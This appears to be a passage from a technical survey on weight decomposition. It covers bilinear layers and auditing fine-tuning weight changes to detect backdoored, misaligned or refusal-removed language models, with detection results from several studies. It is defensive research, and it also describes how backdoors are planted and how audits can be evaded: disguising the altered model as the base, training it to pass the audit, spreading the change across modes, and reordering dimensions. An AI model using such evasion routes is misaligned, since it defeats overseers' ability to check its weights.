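| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 68% | 62% | 57% |
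| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Adversarial decomposition was therefore no better than chance, or barely better, on the two larger models. Counting only activations with a score above 0.1 raised its result on GPT-2 Small to 53%, but hardly helped on the other models. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Cao and colleagues used the same penalty on the scores for all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this penalty often needs adjusting. However, a version that adjusted it automatically did no better.

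Cao and colleagues got more readable components partly by giving up two of the requirements for faithfulness. Their components don't have to sum to the original weights, and they don't test the unneeded ones in different combinations during training. When they trained transcoders with random ablations, the score fell from 54% to 18% on GPT-2 Small and from 60% to 22% on Qwen-3-8B. They still think such training could be valuable because it encourages components that researchers can remove independently, but they leave combining it with their method to future work.

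Their editing experiments give some direct evidence that the components matter to the model. They chose a feature of the Qwen matrix's output, subtracted from the weights the components that affected it most, and measured the change in every feature. The chosen feature's share of the total change was 6.7 times as large as when they subtracted random components. But this share was still only about 5%, so nearly all of the change was in other features.

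They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and studied how the model completes a sentence with the right name. When they subtracted one query component and one key component from the weights of an attention head known to help with this task, the head largely lost its usual attention pattern. This links those components to the head's behaviour, but doesn't show that they are the only ones involved.

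### Layers with an exact decomposition

A bilinear layer does without the ReLU or GELU of an ordinary MLP and instead multiplies two linear functions of the input together, entry by entry:

y = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

Cao and colleagues cite bilinear layers as a way to build interpretable weights into a model from the start. The idea comes from *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and others (2024). Choose any direction d in the output. The amount that the layer writes along d is

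dᵀy = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ_i d_i (a_i b_iᵀ + b_i a_iᵀ)

and a_i and b_i are the i-th rows of A and B, written as columns. Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors q_k of length one, with eigenvalues λ_k, and

dᵀy = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

This is exact for every input. If the layer multiplies two inputs x₁ and x₂, for example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The decomposition is then

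x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value changes the result by at most |λ|‖x‖², where λ is the discarded eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for a single matrix, but this bound covers both of the layer's matrices and the multiplication between them.

The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they can blend features in superposition, as SVD modes do. They also depend on d, which a researcher has to choose. The formula covers only one layer. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the input, so the output of ten in a row can contain products of 1,024 input entries, and attention and normalisation complicate it further. A model that uses ReLU or GELU has no such exact form, so its developers would have to replace those layers and retrain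 the model to get one.

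## Auditing the weight changes made by fine-tuning

Teams that deploy an open-weight language model often use a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama 2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Their makers often don't release the training data, but an auditor who also has the base model can subtract its weights and decompose the difference:

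ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

### Why subtract the base model

For the same input x, the outputs of the matrices before and after fine-tuning differ by exactly ΔW x, so the modes of ΔW describe what fine-tuning did to the matrix and leave out everything from earlier training. We also have some reason to expect few strong modes, as in the recurrent networks of Schuessler and colleagues. Each gradient update changes the matrix's output only for inputs with a component along the training input, so training on one input over and over adds a single mode. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, is fairly close to this case because every poisoned training example contains the same phrase.

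Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether subtracting the initial weights matters, using five versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. A monitor built on the modes of ΔW flagged at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts in each version and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A monitor built on the modes of W_tuned flagged every triggered prompt in two versions, 41% in a third, and 6% to 7% in the other two. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations, so in those last two versions it did worse than flagging prompts at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the initial weights is the main cause.

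### How many modes the change has

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune, limits the number of modes in advance. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,

W_tuned = W_base + (α/r) B A

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a constant. Training adjusts only B and A, which together are called an adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and ΔW has at most 16 modes.

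Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, can produce high-rank changes. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model whose matrices have rank at most 768, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The effective rank of the changes, a measure that counts weak modes less than strong ones, was consistently above 400. The task needed far fewer modes, since a rank-one adapter in each matrix reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning. An auditor of a fully fine-tuned model still has to account for all the modes that training produced, including any the task didn't need.

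A strong mode doesn't necessarily help with the task the model was fine-tuned for. LoRA often gives a matrix strong new singular vectors that are nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions, and almost never found any among the ten strongest modes after full fine-tuning. In one RoBERTa model that identified duplicate questions, they weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix by 30%. This left accuracy on the task unchanged but undid a third of the damage to the model's general language ability.

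### One direction can misalign a model

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Work from 2025 produced it with a rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is, using the same kind of adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on risky financial advice.

With r = 1 and the α of 256 used there, the change is

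ΔW = 256 b aᵀ

At each token, the adapter computes one number, aᵀx, and adds 256(aᵀx)b to the matrix's output. The adapter can cause misalignment, on any subject, only through this number. An auditor could record it for every token, see which texts make it large, and remove the whole change by setting it to zero.

The meaning of b is harder to establish because it depends on what later layers do with it. Manvi and Tajreen's tests in Gemma showed that token labels can be poor predictors of this later use. Low rank also doesn't show that an adapter is safe, since both harmful and harmless adapters can have rank one.

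### Monitoring the leading modes

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor works while the model is in use:

1. Compute ΔW for each layer's attention-output matrix and second MLP matrix, and keep the output directions of the 20 strongest modes of each.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activity at any token.
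3. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If all inputs come from the same distribution, the n-th input has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new record along a given direction, so false alarms become rarer over time.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. They trained the fully fine-tuned versions themselves, while other researchers had made the LoRA versions and the ones trained with poisoned human feedback.

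| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
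| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One rare phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that miss to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", because their frequent use in ordinary conversations would have widened the normal ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three rare words, the monitor still caught only 53% of prompts and 70% of replies. It also did worse on an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which often produced incoherent text. On average, it flagged between 56% and 99% of those models' replies, depending on the trigger.

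The informative direction need not be the strongest. In one of the models trained with poisoned feedback, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

The monitor can also detect questions about material that a model was trained to forget. It flagged 91% of replies to such questions in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36% in one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

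All of these tests measure whether the monitor notices a trigger when someone uses it. Before deployment, the method can find only behaviours that the auditor's sample texts set off, and Zhong and Raghunathan say it can't find a backdoor if no sample contains the trigger. They ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another model label the texts that were most extreme along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 labels mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often when tested, in 50% of replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

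For OLMo, however, no label mentioned politics, although 2% to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning data was political. This data may not have changed the model's behaviour, as Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, but the result would look the same if the method had missed a change.

### Reading the change without running the model

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to detect backdoors without any sample text. They computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. In each of three model families, a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters correctly labelled all 100 new ones. The backdoored test adapters used the same two types of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training set, so the test doesn't show that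 the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack.

They also looked for the backdoor's output, "HACKED", among the 20 tokens closest to the leading mode's output direction. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a form of the word ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned, it was usually absent from the list, so an auditor who read only the leading mode would have missed the backdoor in most of those adapters, although the classifier still flagged them.

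In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read a one-page summary of each weight change. The changes came from fine-tuning versions of Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the fine-tuned model write code that sent its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

The first table on the page listed tokens close to the 16 strongest modes of each change and to the most altered neurons. But in three models Bulut examined during development, 16 modes held only 15% to 19% of the squared weight of a typical MLP change. The first table's directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut therefore added a second table, which used the whole change in the last MLP layer. It listed the tokens that this change made more likely after each of 115 common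 code tokens or in its place.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor, LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the redirect in all 40 models it flagged in the first row. When told in its instructions that the redirect was intended, it flagged only one of the 47 models, so its verdict depended on knowing what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

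The LoRA failure was due more to interpretation than to truncation. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table was empty. The changes to the heads' OV matrices had rank at most 16, so the first table's 16 modes captured them completely. Even so, "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages. The pages also left out changes to the QK matrices, which affect where a head attends.

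Running the models worked better. Bulut ran each fine-tuned model and its base on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models.

Most of these methods look for the backdoor's effect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find the trigger itself by ranking every token in the vocabulary using only the weights. A word from the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models trained with a penalty, other tokens ranked above it overall. It still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which place to trust.

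*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) measures where a weight change lies between known harmful and harmless ones. The measure rises steadily as the training data rewards more compliance with harmful requests. It is weaker on backdoors. According to Bulut, it scored a backdoored model above a clean one about 72% of the time, and it needed examples of backdoored models to do so.

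### Public models altered by other people

The most realistic test of these audits is on models that strangers have altered and published. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) collected 57 public models whose ability to refuse requests had been removed, and 37 with harmless changes. The audit combined the size of a pattern in ΔW with a measure of how differently the model's activity responds to requests it should refuse. Using both signals, it ranked a model that had lost its ability to refuse above a harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 84% and 90% for the signals separately. On model families left out when setting the threshold, the audit missed 4 of the 57 and had a false-alarm rate of 11%.

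This is a good result for a known kind of alteration, but Hurtado also found two ways to evade the audit. Someone can present the altered model as the base model, which makes ΔW zero. Someone who controls the weights can also train the model to pass the audit while still giving unsafe answers.

Bulut describes another test, by Zeng and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both inspect the weights and run the model. Of 114 models with a backdoor planted in a few neurons, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra's low count is weak evidence about its false-alarm rate, though, because it gave no verdict on the other 102.

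### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that one fine-tuned model in 1,000 contains Bulut's main backdoor, and that the audit performs as it did in the test. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones. Only one flag in 27 would be correct, so each flagged model would need a further check. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 6,600 chance of containing the backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the audit. The audit never found the one-character change, so passing would provide no reassurance that a model lacks it.

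A weak mode can also be dangerous if the trigger creates a large input along it. An auditor who read only the 20 strongest modes would miss it, and ordinary test prompts might never activate it.

An attacker who knows the method can make the audit harder. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that training could spread a malicious change over many modes, but they do not test this. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that reordering a model's hidden dimensions would defeat their subtraction, although the unusually large difference from the base model would be a warning sign. Even a perfect account of ΔW would miss a backdoor already in the base model.

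*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some planted behaviours can't be detected efficiently even from a model's complete weights, so better methods won't remove every limit on auditing.
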